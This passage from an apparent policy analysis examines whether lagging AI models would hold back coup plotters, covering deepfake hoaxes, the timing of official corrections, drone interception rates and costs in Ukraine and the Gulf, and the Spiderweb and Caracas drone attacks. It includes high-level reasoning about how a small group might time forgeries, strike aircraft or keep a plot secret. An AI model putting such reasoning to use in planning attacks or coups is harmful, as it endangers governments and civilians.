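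Some recent cases support this, at least for photographs. After US strikes hit a school in Minab, Iran, on February 28, 2026, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small graves. Accounts belonging to the Iranian opposition abroad called it AI-generated, but later checks confirmed that it was authentic, according to *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026). The Iranian state had itself spent decades dismissing evidence of its own violence as fabricated. A government that wants people to believe its denial on the night of a coup needs to have been truthful for years beforehand.

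Calling something a deepfake can also be an honest mistake. The Daily Chronicle's *Oregon Democrats decried a deepfake — then the evidence fell apart* (2026) reports that Democrats in Oregon denounced a supposed deepfake of a local candidate in October 2026. A prominent news outlet reported the claim as fact, but the evidence did not hold up.

### False coups and real wars in 2025 and 2026

In December 2025 a 17-year-old in Burkina Faso used AI to make a fake news report about a coup in France, with police lights and the Eiffel Tower. He had learned the techniques online, according to News Central's *Burkinabe Teen Has No Regrets Over Fake Coup Video*. *Fake news about coup*, from heise online, reports that Facebook refused President Emmanuel Macron's request to remove the video and that an African head of state sent Macron a worried message. The video had more than 16 million views before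 its maker took it down, according to Nichol's *African leader fooled by fake report of French 'coup'*. The video changed nothing in France, where anyone could see that the government was still in place, and the African leader could ask Macron directly. During a real coup in a smaller country, foreign governments might have nobody to ask while they decide whom to recognize.

A May 2025 hoax about a coup in Ivory Coast didn't need AI. Someone put a picture of President Alassane Ouattara over footage of gunfire from the conflict between India and Pakistan, according to the BBC's *Why 'pan-Africanist' influencers pushed rumours of a coup*. CJID's *Inside the Coup that Never Happened* reports that one post claiming a coup got more than 312,600 views on X. An hour before the gunfire video, its maker had urged Ivorian soldiers to rise up, but the soldiers did not do so.

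The clearest attempt to bring down a government with forgeries was an Israeli-backed campaign that used AI-generated videos to urge Iranians to overthrow theirs. Citizen Lab researchers uncovered it in 2025, and the lab's *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026) mentions the finding. There seems to be no evidence that the videos led people to revolt.

Forgeries may have done more harm during Israel's attacks on Iran in June 2025. Israel sent residents of Tehran vague evacuation notices, some in the middle of the night and during a communications blackout. Fake emergency alerts made with AI circulated alongside the official messages, and people had to guess which were real, according to Alimardani and Rigot. They don't say how many people guessed wrong, and it would be very hard to find out.

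No forged recording from these two years seems to have clearly decided a coup, a war or an election. In Romania, too, the published evidence concerned accounts and money more than forged recordings. But most of these forgeries reached people who had days to find out the truth.

### When a few hours are enough

Chesney and Citron use the term "decisional chokepoint" for a short period in which people make a decision they can't take back. They give the 2017 French election as an example of bad timing by an attacker. Russian hackers released documents stolen from Macron's campaign, some of them altered. The campaign and journalists still had time to point out the flaws, which was one of several reasons the release failed.

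A forged order telling troops to stay in their barracks may need to be believed for only three hours, until the officers behind it control the ministries and the broadcaster. If experts prove the next morning that the order was forged, it will be too late for the troops to defend the buildings.

The earlier formula for corrections, 1 − r × c, shows what matters here if the reach r grows over time. Suppose everyone in the audience believes the forgery at first. The government's correction goes out after d hours, and every h hours after that it reaches half of the people it hasn't reached yet. A share c of those it reaches believe it. At time T, later than d, the share still deceived is

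1 − c × (1 − 2^(−(T − d)/h))

With invented but plausible numbers, the results are:

| Delay before the correction (d) | Time to reach half the rest (h) | Share who believe it (c) | Still deceived after 3 hours | Still deceived after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 1 hour | 90% | 55% | 10% |
| 2 hours | 1 hour | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| 2.5 hours | 1 hour | 100% | 71% | 0% |
| 30 minutes | 1 hour | 90% | 26% | 10% |
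| 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 90% | 13% | 10% |

A better detector can at most raise c to 100%, which lowers the share deceived after three hours from 55% to 50%. Sending the same correction an hour and a half earlier lowers it to 26%. If the forensic analysis takes an extra half hour, the government does worse by waiting for it, even if the analysis convinces everybody. By the next day, a better detector helps more than an earlier correction, because only c still affects the share deceived.

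A government often doesn't need a detector. Zelensky knew he hadn't surrendered, and a ministry can usually call the general whose voice is on a recording. Forensic evidence is more useful to outsiders, such as broadcasters and foreign governments, and when nobody can reach the person shown.

Exposure the next day can still hurt the officers, because troops who learn that a forgery kept them in their barracks may turn against the people who made it. This risk is smaller if the officers already control the broadcaster.

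The armed forces can also make the hours matter less with a standing rule that no unit may stand down because of a video or a voice message, and that commanders must confirm such an order in person or over a line they already trust. An attacker then has to deceive commanders in person or over that line, and no video generator makes that easier. The rule also has to cover what a unit does when every line is dead, because the officers may have cut the lines.

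## Long-range attack drones against air defense

Stopping a drone on its way to a power station takes a weapon, which costs money every time. The Shahed-136, an Iranian design, is a small propeller-driven aircraft that flies to a target far behind the front and explodes on impact. It is slow, at about 185 kilometers per hour, and carries much less explosive than most missiles. Russia builds its own version, the Geran, and has sent tens of thousands of these drones to Ukraine. Ukraine can shoot most of them down, but the share that gets through and the price of stopping the rest have changed several times.

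### Launches and interceptions

Russia launched its first few Shaheds in September 2022 and about 250 that October. By the second half of 2025 it was launching 5,000 to 6,000 a month, according to *The Geography of Coercion* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) reports 54,538 launches in 2025, of which Ukraine stopped 47,275, or 87%. Late that year about 60% of the drones were built to strike, and the rest were decoys meant mainly to draw fire.

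For 2026, *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (The Kyiv Independent) gives the figures for May, when launches peaked. *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (Armed Forces of Ukraine) gives the October figures. The November figures come from *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026), a newsletter that adds up the Ukrainian air force's daily reports.

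| Month | Launched | Share stopped | Not stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 3,904 | 97% | 102 |
| October 2025 | 5,298 | 81% | 989 |
| December 2025 | 5,131 | 83% | 886 |
| May 2026 | nearly 7,500 | about 95% | about 375 |
| October 2026 | 6,473 | 75% | 1,614 |
| November 2026 | 6,421 | 82% | 1,137 |

Nearly all of these numbers originally come from the Ukrainian military, which has an interest in looking effective. They also differ slightly. Owl Insight's total for October is 5,984, almost 500 below the official one, perhaps because the newsletter mainly covers night attacks. The 95% for May is the peak rate, so the actual number of drones that got through that month may be higher than 375. A drone that Ukraine didn't stop hasn't necessarily hit anything, since some are decoys and some presumably crash.

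Even so, the change between May and October 2026 is too large to be a counting error. Russia launched fewer drones in October than in May, but about four times as many got through. The main reason is a new generation of jet-powered Gerans that fly at 500 to 600 kilometers per hour. Ukraine stopped about 55% of the jets in September, according to *Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in November* (Myronyshena, 2026). The share rose to 66% in October and about 73% in November. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) reports 77% for the last week of November, compared with 91% for other drones.

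Nobody seems to have a reliable count of the jets. Ukraine's prime minister said Russia launched about 530 in August. But Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* quotes a presidential adviser who counted more than 2,500 by August 30, and President Zelensky spoke of about 800 in four days at the end of the month. The prime minister's figure must be wrong or incomplete.

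### A missile costing millions

The cost-exchange ratio is the cost of stopping one attacking weapon divided by the cost of that weapon. If the defender uses n interceptors on average for each drone it stops, and each interceptor costs c, while the drone costs a, the ratio is

n × c / a

Shaheds cost roughly $25,000 to $40,000 each, according to AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states. The most advanced missile for the American Patriot air defense system, the PAC-3 MSE, costs about $4.4 million. That price comes from a $12.2 billion budget request for 2,798 missiles, reported in Army Recognition's *U.S. Army Seeks 2798 Patriot PAC-3 MSE Interceptors*. If one missile stops one $35,000 drone, the defender spends about 125 times what the drone cost, or about 250 times if the defender fires two missiles to be safe.

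Persian Gulf countries faced these prices during the 2026 war with Iran. In the first days, the United Arab Emirates detected 689 Iranian drones and intercepted 645 (94%). Seenthis' *Cost asymmetry in Gulf air defense exposes long-term sustainability risks* puts the cost of the 689 drones at $13.8 million to $34.5 million. Stopping 645 drones with one PAC-3 MSE each would have cost $2.8 billion. The Emirates presumably used cheaper weapons against many of them, but AGSI confirms that Gulf defenders repeatedly fired missiles costing millions of dollars at drones costing tens of thousands.

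Missile stocks also fell quickly. Defenders in the region used more than 800 Patriot missiles in the first few days, according to a New York Times report cited by Al Manassa. War on the Rocks reports that by April the United States had used nearly half of its Patriot stockpile and more than half of its missiles for THAAD, another defense system. Many of these interceptors must have been fired at ballistic missiles, which are much harder to stop by other means, so drones caused only part of the shortage.

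A defender facing a cost ratio of 125 isn't necessarily losing, because the ratio leaves out the value of what the drone would have destroyed. A $4.4 million missile that saves a $50 million transformer is worth its price. A rich country can also afford a bad ratio against a poor one for some time, but it can't always replace its missiles in time. An analyst at RUSI, a British defense think tank, told BBC News that some components take so long to obtain that manufacturers can't quickly increase production, even if the Gulf states want to buy more.

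### An interceptor costing $2,300

Ukraine couldn't have afforded to fire a Patriot missile at each of 54,538 drones. Its engineers adapted hobby drones into interceptors that chase and ram attacking drones. A typical interceptor, the Sting, costs about $2,300. Using it instead of a Patriot against a $35,000 Shahed lowers the ratio of the defender's cost to the attacker's from 125 to 0.07. If the defender loses three interceptors for each Shahed it stops, the ratio is still only 0.2, so the attacker spends five times as much. The two sides spend the same amount at about 15 interceptors per Shahed, excluding crews and sensors.

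At one point in 2026, Ukraine was deploying more than 1,500 interceptor drones a day, according to The Jerusalem Post. At the Sting's price, a day's supply cost less than one PAC-3 MSE. Interceptors brought down about 10% of incoming Shaheds over the winter and roughly half by early June, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia turns to 500-km/h Geran-4 jet drones to outrun Kyiv's cheap interceptors* (2026). In April, Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Qatar signed a ten-year agreement to obtain the interceptor technology. Ukrainian operators claim that their interceptors now hit 97% of incoming Shaheds, according to ORF Middle East, but Ukraine is selling the interceptors, and the national figures are lower.

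Russia responded by making its drones faster. Ukrainian military intelligence calls the jet-powered Geran-4 a countermeasure to the interceptors (DroneXL, 2026). Patriot missiles and fighter aircraft can stop a jet drone much as they stop a cruise missile, but most interceptor drones are too slow to catch one. Stopping one therefore costs between $2,000 and $4 million, depending on the weapon (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save*). Only crews with one of the few interceptors that are fast enough can do it at the low end of that range.

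Russia also paid much more for faster drones. Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no 'antidote' to Russia's new jet-powered drones* (2026) cites estimates that the jets cost several times as much as the old drones. The exact price isn't public. A leaked offer priced the original Iranian jet version at $1.4 million, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *The jet threat* (2026), but Russia's own version probably costs far less.

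What the attacker pays for each drone that gets through is a useful companion to the cost-exchange ratio. If a drone costs a and the defender stops a share q, it is

a / (1 − q)

Suppose a propeller drone costs $35,000 and a jet four times as much, $140,000. The second price is a guess.

| Drone and period | Share stopped | Attacker's cost per drone that gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Propeller, December 2025 | 83% | $206,000 |
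| Propeller, May 2026 | 95% | $700,000 |
| Jet, September 2026 | 55% | $311,000 |
| Propeller, October 2026 | 89% | $318,000 |
| Jet, October 2026 | 66% | $412,000 |
| Jet, late November 2026 | 77% | $609,000 |

Better defenses more than tripled the price of a successful strike between December and May, and the jets brought it down again. By October, Russia would have paid less per success with propeller drones than with jets, possibly in part because the jets were keeping Ukraine's defenders busy. If a jet costs only twice as much as a propeller drone, the October figure for jets drops to $206,000, which is less than the figure for propeller drones. Accounting for decoys would lower all the figures, because decoys cost less than strike drones.

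### The thirty that arrive

If Russia sends 300 drones and Ukraine stops 90% of them, 30 arrive. In general, when the attacker sends N drones and the defender stops a share q, the number that get through is

N × (1 − q)

If a defender stops 90% of drones, doubling a raid from 300 to 600 raises the number that get through from 30 to 60. To get back to 30, the defender has to stop 95%, which means halving the share it misses. On the night of December 26, 2025, one of Ukraine's best that month, Ukraine stopped about 95% of the 519 drones Russia launched, and 25 got through.

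Several things keep a defender from raising q much further, starting with the difficulty of detecting the drones. BISI's *The Shahed model* explains that radars built to watch for ballistic missiles can miss a small aircraft flying low. StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* reports that Ukraine filled part of this gap with Sky Fortress, a network of nearly 10,000 cell phones on poles that listen for the engines and help direct trucks with machine guns. Meduza notes that these acoustic sensors relied on the distinctive sound of a piston engine, which a jet engine doesn't make.

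Faster drones also give defenders less warning. If a sensor picks up a drone 25 kilometers from its target, the defenders have about eight minutes at 185 kilometers per hour and three minutes at 500. Oleksandr Saienko, a former Ukrainian brigade commander, told Euromaidan Press that a delay of several dozen seconds may make it impossible to intercept a fast jet. Within those few minutes, someone also has to decide whether to use a scarce missile on the drone.

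Reload time matters as well as the stockpile, because interceptors in a warehouse can't stop drones that arrive while the launcher is empty. Interceptor drones also need trained crews, and a shortage of trained people can limit the attacker too. Anokhin suggests that Russia's launches leveled off in 2025 partly because more of its drones carried live video links, which require skilled operators.

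The defender's hardest limit may be the number of places to protect. An attacker can choose among thousands of substations, ports, rail junctions and apartment blocks, while the defender has to cover them all or leave some exposed. CSIS counted 358 reports of damage across Ukraine's regions in 2023, 650 in 2024 and 1,553 in 2025. Targets near the front or the Russian border suffer most because the flight is short. On some days in 2025 when Russia sent only 100 to 200 drones, 40% to 50% got through.

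Russia has the same problem. Its defense ministry says it destroyed 15,848 Ukrainian drones in November 2026, according to Owl Insight. Ukrainian attacks that month still affected about 60% of Russia's oil refining capacity, according to Militarnyi's *Deep Strikes in November* (2026). "Affected" could mean anything from minor damage to a closed refinery, and the ministry doesn't publish how many drones Ukraine launched, so outsiders can't calculate the share Russia stopped. But Russia evidently couldn't protect all its refineries, even with one of the world's largest air defense forces.

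A dozen dismissed officers couldn't run a campaign like this, whichever AI model they had, because launching 6,000 drones a month takes factories. They might get hold of a few dozen that an army unit already owns. If the defenders stop each drone with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − q^N

If q is 90%, the officers have a 65% chance of at least one hit with ten drones and a 96% chance with thirty. A single hit with a small warhead might knock a broadcasting tower off the air for the night, but it won't destroy a ministry. The calculation assumes that the capital has defenses as good as Ukraine's, which few countries have.

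### What runs on the chip

AI helps both sides, mostly as small programs. Ukraine's interceptors carry a camera and a computer that can recognize a target and steer toward it in the final stage of the chase. Meduza reports that this made interceptors much more effective and left operators with little to do beyond launching in the right direction. A country can therefore train crews faster. On the ground, software can combine reports from different sensors, separate drones from birds and decoys, and suggest which weapon to use on each target. Saienko expects such automation to become necessary as drones get faster.

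The main attraction for the attacker is a drone that still works when the defender jams its signals. A drone that depends on satellite navigation or a radio link can lose its way, but one that recognizes its target by camera can carry on. Russia has begun to use such drones. Euromaidan Press mentions a version of the Geran-4 that finds targets with machine vision and a Geran-5 with a tracking device based on a cheap hobby computer.

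It isn't clear how much difference this has made. Anokhin gives three main reasons, none of them AI, why more drones got through in 2025. Russia chose targets closer to the border, made its drones harder to jam, and let human operators steer some of them by live video.

The newest large models can't run on a drone's small onboard computer. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, which would take up 160 gigabytes even at half a byte each, and the onboard computer has perhaps a tenth of that memory at best. Large models are also too slow. A drone flying at 500 kilometers per hour covers about 140 meters per second, so it would travel 280 meters while waiting two seconds for a model to answer. Picking out an aircraft against the sky is a narrow task that small vision programs already do well and a better chatbot wouldn't improve, so a six-month lag in large models hardly matters on board the drone.

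A better model could matter more in developing the software than on the drone itself. Engineers can use a large model to write and test the small onboard program, or to produce training images of a drone that has rarely been filmed. Each side has to update its software whenever the other changes its drones, and the side with the better model might do so sooner.

The history of the jets suggests this advantage would have been modest. Ukrainian intelligence reported in February 2025 that Russia was setting up production of them. Ukraine recorded only about 180 jets in 2025, and Russia didn't launch them in large numbers until the summer of 2026. Ukraine's first jet-powered interceptor entered service on August 21, 2026, a year and a half after the warning. One Ukrainian engineer told The Kyiv Independent that the slow introduction had given designers time, and they already had prototypes fast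 enough to engage the jets.

Ukraine lacked mass production of interceptors fast enough to catch jet-powered drones. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) blames political and military leaders for failing to anticipate these drones. One government program backed 12 projects for faster interceptors with up to €150,000 each, a total of less than half the price of one PAC-3 MSE missile. A better AI model could have helped the engineers, but mass production also depended on leaders ordering the interceptors.

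### Does growth on both sides help the defender?

Garfinkel and Dafoe doubted that a warship could ever reach defensive saturation against missiles, so they expected the attacker to gain as both sides added more. They used a simple model of an attack on a ship, in which A attacking missiles face D defensive ones. The defender divides its missiles evenly among the attackers. Each defensive missile hits its target with probability P, and an attacking missile that survives hits the ship with probability Q. The expected number of hits is

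Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

If P is 70% and Q is 100%, 10 attacking missiles facing 20 defensive ones each have a 9% chance of surviving, and an average of 0.9 hit the ship. With 100 attacking missiles and 200 defensive ones, each attacker's chance is the same, but an average of 9 hit the ship. A ship that survives one hit may not survive nine, so the attacker gains when both sides increase their missiles in the same proportion.

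They were more hopeful about defensive drones, which can hover in one area, coordinate closely and take on several attackers in turn. Enough of these drones might fill the air around a target. They called this plausible but far from certain. When they wrote in 2019, attacks by large drone swarms were still speculation.

The war in the Gulf fits this view of missiles reasonably well. Under the formula, a defender that has to cut back from two interceptors per incoming weapon to one lets 30% through instead of 9%. A hundred more Shaheds cost Iran about $3.5 million, while firing two PAC-3 MSEs at each would cost the defender about $870 million. The Emirates stopped 94% of the drones at first, so the weakness was how long the defense could last.

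Ukraine's experience up to May 2026 seems to support the more hopeful half of the prediction, but it isn't a proper test of the theory. Monthly launches rose by about 42% from October 2025 to May 2026. At a constant success rate, the number of drones getting through would have risen from 989 to about 1,400, but it fell to roughly 375. Ukraine probably increased its interceptors much faster than Russia increased its launches, and the crews and equipment improved as well. The missile formula would also predict fewer hits in that case. A proper test would require both sides to grow at the same rate with the same weapons.

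The interceptors also work differently from the defense Garfinkel and Dafoe imagined, in which hovering drones block every approach to a target. An operator usually sends one interceptor after a particular drone that a sensor has already found. Nobody has yet surrounded a Ukrainian power station with hovering drones, so the mechanism that was supposed to favor the defender remains untested. It would be easier to test around a single building or ship than across a country the size of Ukraine.

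In Anokhin's figures for single nights, only 5% to 9% of drones got through in three of the largest attacks of December 2025, which had 519 to 653 drones each. Those rates are far below the rates in some smaller attacks. The difference may have little to do with the number of drones, because the large attacks also tended to include more decoys and to fly deep into Ukraine, past many more defenders.

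Neither formula includes the attacker's ability to change its weapon when the old one stops working, though Garfinkel and Dafoe do recognize that new technology can change the balance directly, apart from any growth in numbers. By May, Ukraine was close to saturation against propeller drones. Russia then shifted production to jet drones, which most of Ukraine's interceptors couldn't catch, and by August it was making about 3,000 a month. Ukraine has been catching up again since September, but it now needs faster interceptors for the jets and enough of the old ones for the propeller drones, which Russia still launches by the thousand.

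## Small drones launched near the target

A small drone launched a few kilometers from its target flies for only a few minutes, so defenders have fewer chances to stop it than a Shahed, which spends hours over defended territory. In Caracas in August 2018, plotters flew explosive drones at a parade attended by Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but the attack failed. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine's security service hid drones in trucks, launched them beside Russian bomber bases, and destroyed about a dozen aircraft.

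### The parade in Caracas

Two drones exploded in central Caracas on August 4, 2018, while Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro was speaking. The explosions injured seven members of the National Guard but did not harm Maduro. CNN (2019) calls the attack the first known attempt to kill a head of state with a store-bought drone.

Most of the later evidence suggests that the attack was real, though this wasn't clear at first. The US national security advisor, John Bolton, suggested that Maduro's government might have faked it as a pretext, and the opposition leader Juan Guaidó also suspected this. The investigative group Bellingcat, quoted by DroneDJ, later concluded from public footage that there were two drones, both probably carrying explosives, but could not say who had sent them. One exploded near the parade. The other crashed 14 seconds later, 400 meters from the stage, according to UAS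 Vision. David Smilde, an analyst quoted by WOLA (2018), thought the attack was too amateurish to have been staged, and US officials later told CNN that they believed it was genuine.

A man who said he was one of the organizers told CNN that the group included defectors from the Venezuelan army. He said they had ordered the drones online some weeks before the parade and practiced in rural Colombia. But according to The New Republic, a Venezuelan dissident told Bloomberg that he had seen videos of the group's drones months before the attack. So the preparation took at least several weeks and probably longer. No reliable figure for its cost seems to be public.

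The reason for the failure is also disputed. The organizer said the signal blockers protecting Maduro, which had been off, came back on and set off the explosives too early. A group that claimed responsibility said snipers had shot the drones down (Murison, 2018, *Venezuela President in Apparent Failed Drone Assassination Attempt*). The organizer's account is more detailed, but he had reason to prefer an explanation that didn't blame his own group.

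### Operation Spiderweb

On June 1, 2025, 117 drones attacked four Russian air bases at the same time, after more than a year and a half of preparation, according to the Security Service of Ukraine's *June 1, 2025*. CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* says each drone cost $600 to $1,000. A strike on a fifth base failed because explosives went off while a truck was carrying them there, according to Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025). The driver died. According to Mediazona's *Free but not quite yet* (2026), he and the other four drivers had not known what they were carrying, and in September 2026 a Moscow court released the four survivors from detention after prosecutors conceded they had insufficient evidence against them.

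Ukraine says it destroyed 41 aircraft worth more than $7 billion, but every outside count is much lower. bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb destroyed fewer Russian bombers than claimed* (2025) reports an estimate that two US officials gave Reuters, and Mediazona (2025) cites a NATO estimate. The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* collects analysts' readings of satellite images and drone footage. Liang's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (2025) combines such readings with officials' statements.

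| Source | Aircraft hit | Aircraft destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Security Service of Ukraine | 41 | 41 |
| US officials | about 20 | 10 or 11 |
| NATO | not given | 10 to 13 |
| The Insider | up to 23 | 15 |
| Liang | not given | 12 |

The twelve aircraft Liang counts are eleven bombers and a cargo plane, all at two of the bases. Outsiders couldn't confirm that the other three of the five planned strikes destroyed anything, although drones apparently damaged two radar aircraft at a third base. A Russian indictment puts the total loss at 2 billion rubles, or $26 million, according to Kyiv Post's *Russia Hits Truck Drivers in Devastating ‘Operation Spider’ With Terrorism Charges*. That is less than 1% of Ukraine's figure, but Ukraine had reason to overstate the loss and Russia had reason to understate it. Russia can't replace the bombers because it no longer makes them.

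If 117 drones destroyed 12 aircraft, Ukraine used about ten drones, together worth $6,000 to $10,000, for each aircraft destroyed. That figure leaves out the trucks, the agents in Russia and 18 months of an intelligence service's work, which surely cost far more than the drones.

### Starting inside the defenses

Air defense normally comes in layers, so that a weapon that gets past one still has to face the next. If three layers stop shares q₁, q₂ and q₃ of the drones that reach them, the share that gets through all three is

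(1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × (1 − q₃)

If each of three layers stops 60% of the drones that reach it, 6.4% get to the target. Drones launched inside the first two layers have to pass only the third, so 40% get through. In practice, the last layer may stop far fewer than 60% of small drones, because they fly too low for radar-guided defenses to track reliably (American University, 2025). According to CSIS, Russia's air defense systems failed to detect or intercept the drones in time.

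Olenya, one of the bases, is about 1,900 kilometers from Ukraine. A Shahed flying at 185 kilometers per hour would need about ten hours to get there. The Spiderweb drones took off only six kilometers away, according to The Barents Observer, and would have covered that distance in four and a half minutes at an assumed speed of 80 kilometers per hour. At the same speed, a drone launched 500 meters from a parade would arrive in about 23 seconds, which is hardly enough time for a bodyguard to identify it.

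To stop attackers from launching within six kilometers of a base, the defender would have to watch 113 square kilometers around every base. Russia had to protect all its bomber bases at once, while Ukraine could choose a few and pick the day. This is another case of gap exploitation. Russia's size and the remote bases' distance from the front made the gaps larger, though both had seemed to protect the bases.

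A president is easier to protect in one respect, because the guards protect only one person and can take their equipment along. That may be partly why the Caracas attack failed and Spiderweb succeeded, though the attackers differed so much in skill that we can't tell from two cases. But a president in a capital has hundreds of thousands of people within six kilometers, and the guards can't search them all.

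### What the attackers owed to AI

None of the accounts of Caracas describes AI playing a role. Reports on Spiderweb conflict. The Polish research institute OSW (2025) described drones that took off autonomously and used AI for guidance. CSIS concluded that people had flown them remotely and that AI had probably helped keep them stable and find their targets. It notes that nobody has publicly confirmed any autonomous strike. CEPA, another Washington think tank, found no direct evidence of AI guidance.

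Even if OSW was right, the AI involved was modest. CFR, an American foreign policy institute, says that AI in this context often means simple algorithms trained on very specific data, not the most advanced language models. As with long-range drones, using AI six months behind the frontier would have made almost no difference.

CEPA attributes the success to planning, creativity and deception rather than cutting-edge hardware. Ukraine had agents who could work inside Russia for months and leave before the attack. It knew where the bombers would be and kept the plan secret for a year and a half. If any one of these had been missing, the best targeting software would have been useless. The Caracas group also had to get its drones near the president without attracting attention, and it did so seven years earlier with no reported use of AI.

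AI could matter more in the future because it can let a drone finish its flight when jamming cuts the radio link. If the organizer in Caracas was right, signal blockers saved Maduro's life. Drones that don't need the link would weaken that defense, and the small programs they require are already in use in Ukraine.

### How much a small group could repeat

In a review a year after Spiderweb, CEPA judged that the operation's manpower, planning and spycraft are not easy to replicate, and that Russia is now better prepared. CEPA considers smaller attacks possible and easy to scale up.

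Small attacks do happen. In November 2026, a drone apparently dropped an explosive on a police station in the Colombian town of El Pital and hurt one officer, according to The Rio Times' *Drone Hits Colombian Police Station* (2026). In July, guards in Madagascar reportedly foiled a plot to kill the interim president with explosive drones, according to the Turkish newspaper Star's *Cumhurbaşkanı Randrianirina'ya suikast girişimi! Patlayıcı yüklü İHA'larla takibe aldılar* (2026). The Madagascar report calls for caution because a government that says it foiled a plot controls most of the evidence.

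The dismissed officers would probably find it harder to keep a long plan secret than to obtain a few drones. Suppose that each of m people has a probability p per month of giving the plot away, by talking, by making a mistake or by having second thoughts. The chance that the plot is still secret after t months is

(1 − p)^(m × t)

With twelve people and an invented p of 1%, a plot has a 70% chance of staying secret for three months but only an 11% chance of staying secret for 18 months. An intelligence service can select and train its people and work from a country where the target's police have no power. The officers would have to do everything under surveillance by the government they want to overthrow. The New Republic reports that Maduro's security forces had already broken up a separate plan to capture him and arrested many of those involved.

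AI could help the officers by doing some of the planning and paperwork. If that let four people do the work of twelve, the chance of keeping an 18-month plot secret would rise from 11% to 48%. An older model might well be good enough for this work. It couldn't give the group access to a guarded base, but serving officers who join the plot might already have it. Governments therefore have good reason to make it safe for soldiers to report a plot, and doing so doesn't depend on which AI model anyone has.

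### Protecting a president and an air base

Jamming is the defense most likely to have stopped either attack, but it is harder to use in a city. CSIS recommends electronic warfare around military sites and efforts to deny attackers the use of mobile networks. Around a remote base, this inconveniences few people. In a capital during a coup attempt, shutting down the phone network would also stop ministers from calling generals and citizens from learning what is happening, which is what the officers attempting the coup want.

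Guns work against drones only at short range and for a few seconds, and in a crowded street stray bullets could hit bystanders. At one of the Spiderweb launch sites, onlookers threw stones and fired small arms at the drones but didn't stop the attack. Nets and screens can protect stationary targets, such as a parked helicopter, but do little to protect a president walking through a crowd.

CSIS's *Relative Superiority in the Drone Age* points out that air bases are large, fixed and easy to see, and suggests hardened shelters, decoys and mobile jammers. Shelters seem especially promising for a small country, which may have only a few aircraft to protect. But they have to be strong. In 2026 an Iranian Shahed, which is much larger than the Spiderweb drones, left a large hole in a hangar at a British base in Cyprus. CEPA notes that the United States lost aircraft parked in the open during the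 war with Iran, nearly a year after the Spiderweb attack on Russian bombers had shown the danger.

A government can also spread its aircraft over more bases or move them farther away. Russia moved bombers to its Far East after the attack, which made missions against Ukraine more complicated and much more expensive, according to The Insider's *Caught in the “Spiderweb”* (2025). If a government fears a coup, helicopters at a distant base may be safe from the officers but arrive too late to bring loyal troops to the capital.

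To avoid drones, presidents can appear indoors, at short notice, or by video. But a president who avoids crowds is easier to impersonate, and in both Gabon and Israel people quickly began to doubt a leader they saw only on a screen. Brief, unannounced appearances before witnesses may be the best compromise.

The Caracas group would have been hard to stop with sales controls because it bought ordinary drones in one country, practiced in a second and used them in a third. If flights over government buildings are banned, guards can treat any drone there as suspicious. But flight bans don't keep drones out. In 2025, for example, drones forced the Copenhagen and Munich airports to close several times.

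CSIS argues that survival now depends on detecting the raid before it begins, because there is so little time after the launch. Russia had 18 months to notice Spiderweb. A better AI model could probably help defenders most before an attack, for example by connecting scattered reports from police, customs and freight companies. Nobody has shown that it would have uncovered either plot. A government that searches everyone's purchases and movements for conspirators also gains a power that could be abused by someone who later seizes control.

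### What such a strike could do in a coup

Soldiers who seize power still need to take particular places. Soldiers who mutinied in Niger in August 2026 tried to enter the presidential palace, blocked access to state television and held an air base until the presidential guard retook it with Russian help, according to *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup* (Ehigiator, 2026). Nigerian prosecutors allege a similar list of targets in a coup trial, judging by the title of *Inside suspected coup plotters’ secret transition note, attack plan on Villa, military bases, airports* (Mohammed, 2026). It isn't clear whether either case involved drones. The closest examples of drones in a coup are Caracas and the reported plot in Madagascar, but both were plans to kill a leader, and neither is known to have included a plan to take over the government afterward.

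A drone can damage a palace but can't occupy it or give orders to the people inside. Killing the president would create confusion for some hours, and the officers would gain only if enough soldiers then obeyed them instead of the lawful successor. They would gain much less if the line of succession was clear and the successor was somewhere else.

Destroying loyal forces' aircraft could be more useful to officers attempting a coup. If a government has four working transport helicopters and loses three, troops who would have reached the capital in an hour may need a day. But Russia lost far more than that in Spiderweb, and its position in the peace talks that followed didn't change, as CEPA notes. A strike on aircraft helps a coup only if the officers have troops ready to use the delay.

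A failed attack can also help the person already in power. Venezuelan authorities arrested dozens of people after the parade, and activists say some of them were tortured. Maduro stayed in office for more than seven years after the attack, until US forces landed in Caracas and captured him on January 3, 2026, according to Airwars. A president who wants to cancel an election or arrest opponents could use a clumsy drone attack as an excuse, or stage one, and neither would require advanced AI. Independent investigators confirmed from public footage that there had been two drones in Caracas, but they could not tell who had sent them.

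## Where the cases agree and differ, and what a usurper could gain

An attack on a web browser and a raid by small drones use very different technologies, but in both cases, how much a lagging model holds the attacker back depends largely on the same four questions. Is the attacker's part a threshold task? Can the defender reach saturation? How fast does a defense reach everyone who needs it? Is there a remedy that doesn't require a better model than the attacker's? The answers below describe late 2026, and several rest on only one or two experiments.

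| Case | Threshold task for the attacker? | Can the defender reach saturation? | How fast does the defense reach everyone? | Remedy without a better model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown software flaws | Partly | Perhaps, for one program | Days to years after the discovery | Partly |
| Unpatched Firefox | Yes | Only with faster updates | About a week, longer for some users | Yes |
| PHP2Shell | Untested | No | A day for some large hosts, never for many servers | Yes |
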